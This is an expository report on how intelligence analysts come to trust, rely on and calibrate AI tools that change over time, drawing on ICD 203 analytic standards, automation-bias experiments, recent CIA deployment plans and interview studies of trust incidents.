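# Trust and transparency for AI tools that change over time in intelligence analysis

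## Intelligence analysis and the tools it now uses

Intelligence analysis turns what a government has collected about the outside world, much of it secret and some of it false, into assessments that officials can act on. Analysts now do part of this work with AI tools that sort images and intercepted messages, summarise reporting, answer questions and draft text. These tools change while people are using them, through retraining, vendor updates and new data. An analyst who has spent a year learning when to trust a tool's output may now be using a different tool without knowing it. Trust and transparency matter because the analyst has to decide, case by case, how much to rely on the tool's output, and somebody has to answer for the conclusion.

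### From reporting to assessment

In *AI and Expertise*, an article from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin (a pen name) describes how decision-makers delegate sensing and sense-making to an intelligence service, because a policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and a military planner cannot walk up to an enemy's missiles. Collectors do the sensing by recruiting sources, photographing missile sites from orbit and intercepting communications, and analysts do the sense-making.

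Intelligence analysis usually starts with a question, such as whether a neighbouring army is preparing to cross a disputed border. The analyst gathers relevant reporting, asks how each source could know what it reports and why it might mislead, and compares rival explanations. The analyst then writes a product centred on one or more analytic judgements, which are conclusions about the world, usually given with a likelihood and a level of confidence. Managers review the draft and other agencies comment on it before it reaches a policymaker. Much of the reasoning is not passed on with the document. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes the hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed as a lost layer.

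Agencies bring in software mainly because of the volume of material. According to another opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles American satellite imagery and mapping, was taking in 70,000 new data points per second in 2023, or about six billion a day.

Intelligence analysts seldom find out whether they or their software was right, which sets their work apart from most jobs that use similar tools. A doctor who doubts an automated reading of a scan can often order a biopsy, but an analyst may wait years for an answer or get only a partial one. The event may be far in the future, or the question may be what a foreign leader intends to do when that leader has not yet decided. Adversaries also hide what they are doing and sometimes plant false evidence. Warnings are hard to check for another reason. If a government acts on one and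 no attack comes, the warning may have been wrong, or the government's response may have prevented the attack.

Feedback on a tool is slow and patchy. If software ranks a report low and the analyst never opens it, years may pass before anyone learns that the report mattered.

### The American analytic standards

Analysts in the United States follow common standards set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The National Intelligence University (2024), in a 2019 research paper that the government later released, traces the directive to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The estimate used terms of confidence without explaining them, and the search after the 2003 invasion did not find the weapons. In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, Congress responded by requiring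 evaluations of analytic products, including whether they properly expressed uncertainty. The first ICD 203 followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, replaced it with *Analytic Standards* (2015).

The directive asks that analysis be objective, politically independent, timely and informed by all available sources. It then sets nine tradecraft standards, which require a product to:

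1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express the uncertainty in its major judgements and explain where it comes from;
3. keep the underlying information apart from the analyst's assumptions and judgements;
4. assess plausible alternative hypotheses;
5. be relevant to its customers and address the implications for them;
6. argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front;
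7. explain how its judgements have changed or stayed consistent;
8. make the most accurate judgements possible, without dodging the difficult ones;
9. use visual information where that helps.

Standard 8 calls for clear statements of likelihood, timing and outcome because clarity allows their accuracy to be checked "when all necessary information is available". It does not specify when that will be.

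For likelihood, an analyst must pick one of two sets of terms, each tied to the same percentages.

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
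| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale excludes 0 and 100 per cent. If an analyst uses "likely" as the table prescribes, between 55 and 80 of every hundred such judgements should come true, so a single failed "likely" doesn't prove that the analysis was bad. Testing an analyst, or a tool that proposes likelihoods, requires many judgements whose outcomes are known, and questions that never resolve can't be counted.

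Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes how well founded the judgement is, given the evidence, the logic and the analyst's grasp of the topic. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In an invented example from a National Intelligence University paper, an analyst could plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, and add that confidence in this is moderate. Writing that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, with low confidence, would be nonsensical, because an analyst with such poor grounds could hardly be that sure. The paper's criticism is that the same factors affect both measures, as the example shows, that agencies define confidence differently, and that most products appear to default to "moderate". A tool that attaches a confidence score to its output therefore uses a word that people in the field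 have not agreed how to define.

### Explaining a change of judgement

Standard 7 bears most directly on changing software. It requires a product to state how its major judgements compare with those in earlier published analysis, or to say that it is the first coverage of a topic. The explanation may be short, but it must avoid boilerplate and make clear how "new information or different reasoning" led to the judgements. Recurring products, such as a daily crisis report, must note any changes but need not state that nothing has changed. Customers must also be told when two agencies differ significantly.

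Suppose an analyst writes in March that a government is unlikely to resume missile tests, and in June that the chance is roughly even. A reader who has planned around the March judgement wants to know why it changed. A new source may have reported, or the analyst may have rethought an assumption. The change could also come from the software that summarises incoming reporting. If a vendor updated it in May, the new version might give prominence to a report that had been in the files since January. The analyst finds the report striking and raises the estimate. In June the analyst sincerely but wrongly attributes the change to new information, when in fact the software had changed what it selected.

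The opposite case is harder to notice. An update might push contrary reports down the list, so that a judgement stays the same when it should have changed. The daily report would then contain no comment, because the standard doesn't require one when a judgement is unchanged.

Standard 1 already requires a product to identify the methods behind its judgements. This could be read generously to include software, but the directive mentions neither AI nor software versions. The Cipher Brief article calls for the standards to cover the data that go into AI tools, the prompts that analysts write and the reasons for choosing a model. It notes that a more recent directive on AI begins to do this.

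### Four kinds of tool

Most of this software is a decision aid, which offers a classification, ranking, summary or recommendation that a person may accept or reject. Decision aids differ in what the analyst sees when accepting their output. The disputed border can serve as an invented example throughout.

A classifier assigns items to categories, and a ranker puts them in order. For example, 5,000 satellite image tiles of the border region arrive overnight. The software scores each for the presence of a mobile missile launcher and shows the analyst the 40 highest. The analyst opens them, accepts 12 as launchers and rejects 28 as lorries. Besides these 40 visible decisions, the analyst has made 4,960 invisible ones by accepting, without looking, that the other tiles hold nothing of interest. Tools like this have the longest record in intelligence work. Another opinion article in The Cipher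 Brief cites Project Maven, an American military programme that applies computer vision to operational imagery, and the Human Language Technology programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. The latter automates speaker identification and translation across more than 90 languages, so that analysts can sift millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the few that matter.

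Summarisers condense many documents into a short text. For example, a summariser might reduce sixty reports on an army's movements to one page, which says that three sources describe fuel convoys heading for the border. An analyst who opens those three reports might find that two of them repeat the same informant, and correct "three sources" to "two". Checking a sentence against its sources in this way is laborious but possible. If the summary leaves out a report altogether, there is no sentence for the analyst to check.

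Conversational tools, usually built on large language models, let the analyst ask questions in ordinary language. OSIRIS, a CIA platform for open-source (publicly or commercially available) information, produces summaries and lets analysts ask a chatbot follow-up questions about them. Our analyst might ask whether the same brigade has moved to the border in earlier autumns. The tool replies that it did so in two of the past five years, and that the present move is probably an exercise. The analyst checks the two dates and accepts them. The second half of the reply is a judgement about intentions, and the analyst may reject it or ask what supports it. The tool presents facts and interpretation in the same fluent prose, so the analyst has to separate them, as standard 3 requires. In an interview with Fortune (2024), the CIA's technology chief called such systems probabilistic and prone to fabrication.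 He thought them excellent for creative work but would not yet use them where "close enough" is not good enough.

Agents work towards a goal in several steps, each shaped by the result of the one before. For example, an analyst might ask an agent to update last month's border assessment. The agent searches for new imagery, translates a batch of intercepts, discards those it classes as irrelevant, compares the rest with the earlier text and drafts a new key judgement containing the word "likely". The analyst sees the draft, and accepting it also means accepting the search terms, the translations, the decision to discard some intercepts and the choice of "likely", unless the agent pauses for approval or keeps a log that the analyst opens. A military example shows the appeal of agents. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes an Army captain whose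 team built an agent for spot reports during the football World Cup; by his account it cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. That figure comes from the tool's builder and does not measure how often the reports were right.

### Deployment by late 2026

In May 2024 the Fortune interviewer knew of only one large language model in use at scale in the CIA, OSIRIS. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that it had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds that these covered areas such as data processing and translation. The figure therefore counts experiments across the agency and does not show how many analysts rely on a tool when they write.

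Under Ellis's plan, the CIA will place AI "coworkers" inside its analytic platforms, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. They will help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, sort incoming material and flag trends for people to examine. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that they will be on all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He insisted that the software would not do the analysts' thinking, but drafting a key judgement comes close to that, because the first draft includes an initial choice about how likely something is.

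He also said that the CIA wanted several vendors and could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain its use of AI. The background was a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the use of the company's models, after which the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools. An analyst can thus lose a familiar model for reasons unrelated to its performance.

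On 30 June 2026 the director, John Ratcliffe, said that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). The goal is now six months for most acquisitions, and the agency had made nearly 400 in half a year. He said, "We're going to take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go," and argued that no approach is free of risk. He added that good intelligence will always need good judgement and that only people can decide which path to follow. The agency can correct course only if someone notices the error, and the Iraq estimate showed that an error in analysis can go unnoticed until a war exposes it. Faster buying also means that analysts' tools will be replaced more often.

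Other agencies are moving the same way. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the intelligence agencies to procure AI faster (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). The same article, relaying other outlets, describes an NSA reorganisation with a mission centre for AI, due to begin in October and to reach full operation in January 2027. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Across the Pentagon, the generative AI platform GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), though few of them can be intelligence analysts. Agencies also share some systems. Outlook India's *CIA Hacked*, relaying the New York Times, describes a breach of an open-source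 analysis system that the CIA, the NGA and ODNI all used. A fault in such a system could affect analysts at all three agencies at once.

Public detail on allied services is scarcer. Semafor reports that Britain's MI6 was already using AI in 2024, without describing how.

Nearly everything known about the American programmes comes from officials describing their own plans, often to suppliers. They have published counts of projects and purchases, which don't show how often the tools are right or how often analysts overrule them. Ellis has said that analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite the tools' output, according to the Cipher Brief article on Maven and OSIRIS. The article lists open questions, including what level of confidence should accompany a machine-generated insight and how readers can tell the software's synthesis from an analyst's judgement.

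## Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers distinguish between trust (what a person expects of a tool), reliance (what the person does with its output) and trustworthiness (how well the tool performs under the conditions of use). They separate trust from reliance because how often someone uses a tool can be a misleading measure of trust. An analyst may think poorly of a translation tool but use it all day because no linguist is free, while a colleague who thinks highly of it may not use it because it takes ten minutes to load.

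### Where the terms come from

Muir's 1987 work on decision aids introduced the idea of calibrating trust. It holds that a human supervisor must set trust "to a level corresponding to" the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly (quoted in Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022, *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*). People may misjudge the tool, or judge it well but fail to act on that judgment.

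In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people use automation badly. Misuse means relying on it too much, and implies no bad intent. Disuse means neglecting automation that could have helped. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a job without regard to how well people will then perform it. Lee and See give examples of the first two in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

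Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, report that this is now the most common definition in AI research. The definition places trust in the middle of a chain from belief to attitude, intention and behaviour. For example, an analyst reads that a launcher detector did well in tests (belief), expects it to help tonight (attitude), plans to open only the tiles it ranks highest (intention) and does so (behaviour). Lee and See mention other things that can break this chain, including workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the automation and people's confidence in their own ability.

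Trustworthiness needs an equally careful definition, because one tool can have several success rates. In the earlier satellite example, 12 of the 40 tiles that the software flagged showed launchers. If none of the other 4,960 held one, the software sorted 99.4 per cent of all the tiles correctly, yet 70 per cent of its alerts were false. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because the people who set the alarm threshold overlooked how rare the target was. An analyst deciding whether to open an alert needs to know that 30 per cent of alerts are correct, but deciding whether to ignore the remaining tiles requires knowing how many launchers the software misses, which can't be worked out from the alerts.

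### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the tool's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

Resolution is how closely a person's trust matches differences in a tool's capability. For example, a summariser might get 95 per cent of press articles right but only 65 per cent of intercepted conversations. If an analyst expects it to get 81 per cent of the articles and 79 per cent of the conversations right, the analyst's trust differs by only two percentage points while the tool's capability differs by 30. The analyst's average expectation is correct if the two kinds of document are equally common, but the resolution is poor.

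Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the tool or a particular time. An analyst with high functional specificity has separate expectations of how well the tool summarises articles and how well it summarises conversations, instead of one expectation for the summariser as a whole. With high temporal specificity, the analyst's expectations change when the tool's capability changes, whether because the situation has changed or because the tool has. An analyst who formed a view in spring and never revised it has low temporal specificity, which is harmless until the tool's capability changes.

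### Two analysts and one tool

An average can hide a lot. In a constructed example, a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two analysts each accept 80 of its answers, so both acceptance rates match the tool's reliability.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 64 | 78 |
| Right outputs rejected | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 16 | 2 |
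| Wrong outputs rejected | 4 | 18 |
| Over-reliance | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% |
| Under-reliance | 16 ÷ 80 = 20% | 2 ÷ 80 = 2.5% |

The last two rows use these formulas:

- over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

The first analyst accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, which is no better than accepting answers at random. The second accepts 97.5 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, and so can tell good answers from bad.

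Since these are yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one. The first analyst ends up right on 64 + 4 = 68 questions and the second on 78 + 18 = 96. The tool alone would have been right on 80, so the first analyst's rejections made the results worse. If a tool has reliability *q* and a person accepts a random share *a* of its answers, the expected share of correct decisions is *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.8, this equals 0.2 + 0.6*a*, which is highest when the person accepts every answer. A person who knows that the tool is wrong a fifth of the time, but cannot tell which answers are wrong, therefore gains nothing by rejecting a fifth of them.

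Dividing the first analyst's 16 wrong acceptances by all 80 acceptances gives the share of accepted outputs that were wrong. This is 20 per cent, which sounds much milder than 80 per cent but measures something different.

Acceptance also overstates reliance, because the analyst might have reached the same answer unaided. In many experiments, people therefore answer first, then see the tool's advice and can change their answer. Researchers can then measure over-reliance as the share of cases in which people drop a right answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance as the share in which they keep a wrong answer despite right advice. If the first analyst would have made 6 of the 16 errors without help, the tool misled that analyst 10 times.

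### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability warrants. It produces errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission, when a person acts on the software's wrong guidance. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to prefer one's own judgement to an algorithm's despite evidence that the algorithm is better. Both definitions refer to the evidence available at the time, so a single mistake proves neither. An analyst who accepts a usually accurate tool's output after checking it with reasonable care has not shown automation bias, even if the output turns out to be wrong.

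Air defence offers examples of both over-reliance and under-reliance on automation. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification, along with a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

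Automation can also change how a team works. According to the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know*, flight crews given wrong automated cues followed the wrong course more often than crews with a paper checklist, and talked less with each other before deciding.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a national security task, with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as having had "extensive testing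 and training" or as still undergoing it. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct. Participants could then change their initial answer.

They did so 23 per cent of the time. The rate varied with how much people knew about AI. For advice from the algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 per cent among those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent among those with the most. When background was measured by familiarity alone, the rate rose more sharply, from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. In their interpretation, novices avoid the algorithm, people with some knowledge rely on it too much and the best informed fall between the two.

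The experiment supports the curve better than it supports that interpretation. Its main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so taking advice from a well-tested source was sensible. But if the eight kinds of recommendation were equally frequent, as the published proportions suggest, the advice was right only about half the time, regardless of how it was described. People who switched may have been misled about the tool's reliability, which is a different problem from bias.

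In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were similar in age and education. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely to make an automation-bias error and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. They also paid more attention to the tool's own confidence indicators. The cadets were not randomly assigned to training, so the comparison does not establish that training caused these differences, as the headline implies. They were volunteers from 529 cadets the course director had contacted, and they took the survey about two years or more after the public did, a period in which AI chatbots became common. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training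 is probably not representative of the military today.

By contrast, a study of serving personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, although others had feared automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a Journal of Conflict Resolution article whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested a close replica of an AI military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The aversion was especially strong when a strike threatened high collateral damage, and explanations reduced it. Rejecting the system's recommendation may still be reasonable if a wrong strike would be far worse than a missed one, so a high rejection rate alone does not show that people underrate the system.

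These experiments do not establish that people in security work generally trust machines too much or too little. Reliance varies with the task, the stakes, the person's background and the tool's record. People can also over-rely more on better tools. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The total number of errors may still fall. If a tool is wrong 20 times in 100 and a person accepts half of the wrong outputs, 10 errors get through. If an improved version is wrong twice in 100 and the person accepts 90 per cent of the wrong outputs, fewer than two get through. But a person who has almost stopped checking is poorly prepared to catch errors if accuracy later drops.

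### What this means for language models

Defense One describes the cadets as less likely to trust a mistaken chatbot, but the cadets used an algorithm that gave a single answer about an aircraft, so the findings apply to conversational tools only by analogy. One reason for concern, according to Kahn and colleagues, is that AI errors now often appear as plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures.

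Closer evidence is more about trust than about whether people rely on the right answers. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in its survey of earlier work. Do and Geyer found that the format used to express factuality affected trust in AI-generated answers. Han and Ko found that conspicuous errors sharply reduced trust and that later corrections could partly repair it. These results show that trust in conversational systems depends on how answers are presented and on recent errors and corrections. They do not establish whether people end up accepting fewer false answers.

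The formulas also need adapting, because a language model's output is rarely simply right or wrong. Suppose a tool answers a question about a brigade with ten claims, two of them false. An analyst who accepts the whole answer has an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent, even though 80 per cent of the claims were right. An analyst who checks the three most doubtful claims and catches one of the false ones has a rate of 50 per cent. Researchers have to count each claim separately, and the count still excludes anything the tool left out.

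### Questionnaires and behaviour

Most publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires; Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate of 89 per cent. The most common questionnaire, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, dates from 2000 and has twelve items, seven expressing trust and five distrust. Researchers often replace "the system" with "the artificial intelligence" in its items without testing whether the altered scale still works.

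Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale with 1,485 participants, who watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The original scale treats distrust as the opposite end of trust, so researchers can reverse the five negative items and average all twelve. The data did not fit that structure but did fit a model with separate factors for trust and distrust, so a person can score high on both. For example, an analyst might expect a tool to be right most of the time but remain wary of it because its rare mistakes are costly, and a single average would give that analyst a middling score.

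Behavioural measures have a different weakness. They count how often people accept a tool's answer or switch to it, which shows that people relied on the tool but not why. The translation user at the start of this section would therefore score as highly trusting, whatever their reason for relying on the tool.

The two kinds of measure often disagree. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Lee and See report a 1993 finding that, when an automated system's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while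 others detected 18.7 per cent. On that evidence, an agency that used such a questionnaire to identify careless users might choose the wrong people.

Some of the disagreement between trust ratings and reliance arises because workload and self-confidence affect what people do without changing what they think of the tool. Timing also contributes, because a questionnaire usually records one overall verdict, while reliance consists of many decisions on particular cases. Ratings can also change because of things that do not affect the result. Kim and colleagues had 157 people plan university courses with an adviser, in some conditions with AI support. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but those who had seen the adviser make an error trusted the adviser less. Seeing the AI correct the error did not raise their trust in the AI.

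To find out whether trust is well placed, researchers need to measure both trust and reliance, and they need to know the correct answers. Without the correct answers, they can't tell whether a fall in reliance means that people have become more careful or merely more suspicious.

### Calibrated trust or better decisions

Calibrating trust has become the usual aim because simply raising it is a bad one. Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* quotes a researcher who calls increased trust "not the right goal" for systems that will always be imperfect. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, describe calibrated trust as the optimum, where trust exactly matches a system's capabilities and performance and there is no misuse or disuse.

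The two-analyst example already counts against this if calibration means matching an average. Cancro and colleagues make the same point about test results. A user who knows that a system was 99 per cent accurate in testing still does not know whether the present case is one of the 1 per cent it gets wrong, or whether the case resembles the test data at all. They treat calibration as a decision about each case. The goal, which they call complementary performance, is for the person to accept the system's output when the system is likely to do better and reject it when the system is likely to do worse.

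One could go further and drop trust from the account altogether. The policymaker needs a sound judgement, whatever the analyst felt about the software. Two calculations support this view.

Whether an analyst should accept a tool's output depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the output is to be right. Suppose accepting a right output gains *B* compared with rejecting it, and accepting a wrong one loses *C*. Accepting is worthwhile only if the probability that the output is right exceeds *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). If accepting a wrong output loses nine times as much as accepting a right one gains, the threshold is 90 per cent. An analyst who correctly believes that a tool is right 80 per cent of the time, and who knows nothing more about the case, should then reject all its outputs. The under-reliance rate would be 100 per cent, although the analyst's trust was perfectly calibrated and the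 decisions were sensible.

The second concerns what happens after the analyst rejects an output. Many intelligence questions have more than two possible answers, so spotting a wrong output does not supply the right one. If the second analyst noticed the tool's error in 18 cases and finds the right answer in a share *r* of them, the final score is 78 + 18*r*. To beat the tool's 80, the analyst must find the right answer in more than two of those 18 cases. With fewer than two, even excellent discrimination leaves fewer correct answers than the tool alone, though an analyst who reports "unknown" instead of a false answer may still serve the reader better.

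These arguments show that calibration should not be the final goal. The goal is a good joint decision, which depends on costs and the analyst's own skill as well as on trust. But analysts cannot aim directly at a good outcome. They can only decide which outputs to check, and for that they need a fair idea of where the tool is likely to be wrong. Case-by-case calibration is worth pursuing because it gives them that idea, while matching an overall acceptance rate to an overall accuracy figure does not.

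### Calibration when outcomes are unknown

All the formulas so far require someone to know which outputs were right, as the experimenter does in a laboratory. Robohub describes a study in which participants memorised images and then picked them out from similar ones with the help of a decision aid. They trusted highly reliable aids too little and highly unreliable ones too much, but Robohub reports that their trust matched the aids' reliability better as they gained experience. They could also compare the aid's suggestions with their own memory. An analyst can use a tool for a year without being able to check its most important outputs even that well.

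Partial feedback helps less than it seems. If outcomes become known for only ten of the 100 questions in the two-analyst example, the tool will have been wrong on about two of them, and an over-reliance rate based on two cases can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Outcomes may also become known mainly for outputs that somebody acted on, so the sample would leave out what the tool discarded.

An analyst can get feedback by checking a random sample of a tool's output. In the satellite example, suppose the analyst opens a random 100 of the 4,960 tiles that the software ranked low and finds no launcher. The analyst can then be 95 per cent confident that the software missed no more than about 150 launchers, in a region where it found 12. To rule out as few as five missed launchers with the same confidence, the analyst would have to open about 2,200 tiles. Random checks are good at finding common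 errors, such as a summariser miscounting sources, but poor at finding rare and important ones.

For other tasks, the analyst can test the tool on questions that somebody can answer now. A linguist can check a translation, and an analyst can compare a summary with its sources. But success at one function is weak evidence of success at another, so functional specificity matters. A tool that gives the right dates for a brigade's past movements may still misjudge whether the present movement is an exercise.

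Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does and has done, process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation, and purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. When few outcomes are known, this mainly weakens performance as a basis for trust. An analyst may still learn that a ranker gives extra weight to recent reports, or that its designers built it for press articles, not intercepts. Either fact is a reason to check certain outputs more closely, even if no outcome is ever known.

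A measure of how closely a case resembles the tool's training data can serve the same purpose. Cancro and colleagues argue that a high confidence score should be disregarded if the tool also signals that the case is probably outside its training data. They also found researchers using "confidence" both for a system's past performance and for the match with its training data, which adds to intelligence agencies' existing confusion over the word.

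Process and purpose are poorer guides than a record of results, since a suitable method can still fail, but Lee and See cite findings that trust is sturdier when it rests on several bases rather than one. An analyst can seldom calibrate trust to a known success rate for a judgement about a foreign leader's intentions. But the analyst can know which parts of the tool's work have passed a check, on what material and how recently, and can treat the rest as untested.

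## How analysts come to trust a tool

Researchers have seldom been able to watch analysts decide which parts of a tool's work to trust. They have mostly interviewed intelligence professionals about events they remember, and in a few cases have run exercises with invented material. Interviews show what professionals consider a reason to trust a tool, but they do not measure how well the tool worked, so they cannot show whether that trust matched the tool's performance.

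### Incidents in which trust rose or fell

In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) used the critical incident technique, a method of asking people about specific past events instead of their general opinions. Twenty-nine people who had worked in the American military or intelligence agencies each picked an AI tool from their own work and described an event, or a series of events, that had made them gain or lose trust in it. They supplied 30 incidents, all from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

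Explainability and the tool's performance were the most common factors, and most incidents involved at least two factors. *Trustable AI* (Dorton and Harper) had earlier reported results for nine stories from naval intelligence. The table counts the stories in which each factor played a part, whether the tool had that quality or lacked it.

| Factor | Four stories of gaining trust | Five stories of losing trust |
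|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the task | 3 | 3 |
| Endorsement by others | 2 | 0 |
| Errors and false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

Explainability here means that users understand what the software is doing, how, and why. People who understood a tool's algorithm could keep trusting it after a wrong output because they knew why it was wrong. By contrast, one ship's captain did not know whether it was safe to override a tool's navigation recommendations. The absence of predictability is surprising, but one participant's remarks suggest that nobody in submarine warfare expects a tool to be predictable because the work is so ambiguous.

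Dorton and Harper also heard about an event on an aircraft carrier off Virginia. While the watch supervisor was away for a few minutes, a junior watchstander reported a dangerous aircraft to the tactical action officer. The officer nearly sent the whole crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not possibly be in that area. The software was set to label each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. This setting may be sensible, since missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm, but the watchstander did not know about it and took the label to mean the most likely threat. The officer stopped trusting the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section, who needed nearly half the deployment to win that trust back.

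People adapted to a disappointing tool in different ways. One collector of signals intelligence found that a tool was good at pointing out signals that deserved attention but poor at identifying them, and kept using it only for the first job. Lee and See describe this as functional specificity. MITRE (2024), an American non-profit that does research for the government, reports that another user spent hours a day combing through reports after an incident with a tool, found relevant information hard to locate, and used the tool less. MITRE's explanation is that poor usability kept the user from repairing trust. The account comes from a worksheet for developers. As part of the same project, Dorton and Stanley's *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for AI Trust Engineering* (2024) turned incidents like these into questions to ask while building a tool.

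The counts in the table are too small to rank the factors. The method is also biased towards memorable events, and a tool that works without trouble for years produces few of them. The stories are better evidence that certain things happen, such as a user keeping a tool for one task and dropping it for another.

### The part that colleagues play

Most research treats trust as a matter between one user and one tool. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) looks beyond that pair, which is what "supradyadic" means. It reexamined the 30 incidents and found 27 interactions in which other people's dealings with a tool had changed a participant's trust in it.

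Seventeen of the 27 incidents took place before the participant had used the tool. In ten of these, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped develop the tool. One participant complained that the developers knew the mathematics but could not explain it to users. The other seven concerned the people who supplied or labelled the data. In one incident, the analysts who labelled the training data had to decide on every item and could not rate their confidence or answer "I don't know".

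Seven interactions took place during use. In four, people working without the tool confirmed or disputed its output. In one case, another intelligence cell confirmed that a threat the tool had identified was in the area. Two participants lost trust because their colleagues had come to depend on the tool and no longer knew the subject well enough to notice its errors. Another participant gained trust because a technician sat across the hallway and could fix failures quickly.

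The last three came after use. One participant had no way of reporting problems to the developers, and two lost trust because of what colleagues did with the output. In one incident Dorton cites, analysts needed a month or longer to work out a figure that the tool supplied immediately. By then their readers had adopted the tool's figure, and the analysts had to ask those readers to tell their superiors it was wrong.

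Only some of these experiences are evidence about the tool. If annotators had to guess, the software learned from their guesses, so it is reasonable to trust it less. Having a technician across the hallway does not make the next output more likely to be right, although quick repairs do make a failure less disruptive. Users' involvement in development is harder to interpret, because developers who consult analysts may build a better tool, but analysts may also trust the tool simply because they liked being consulted.

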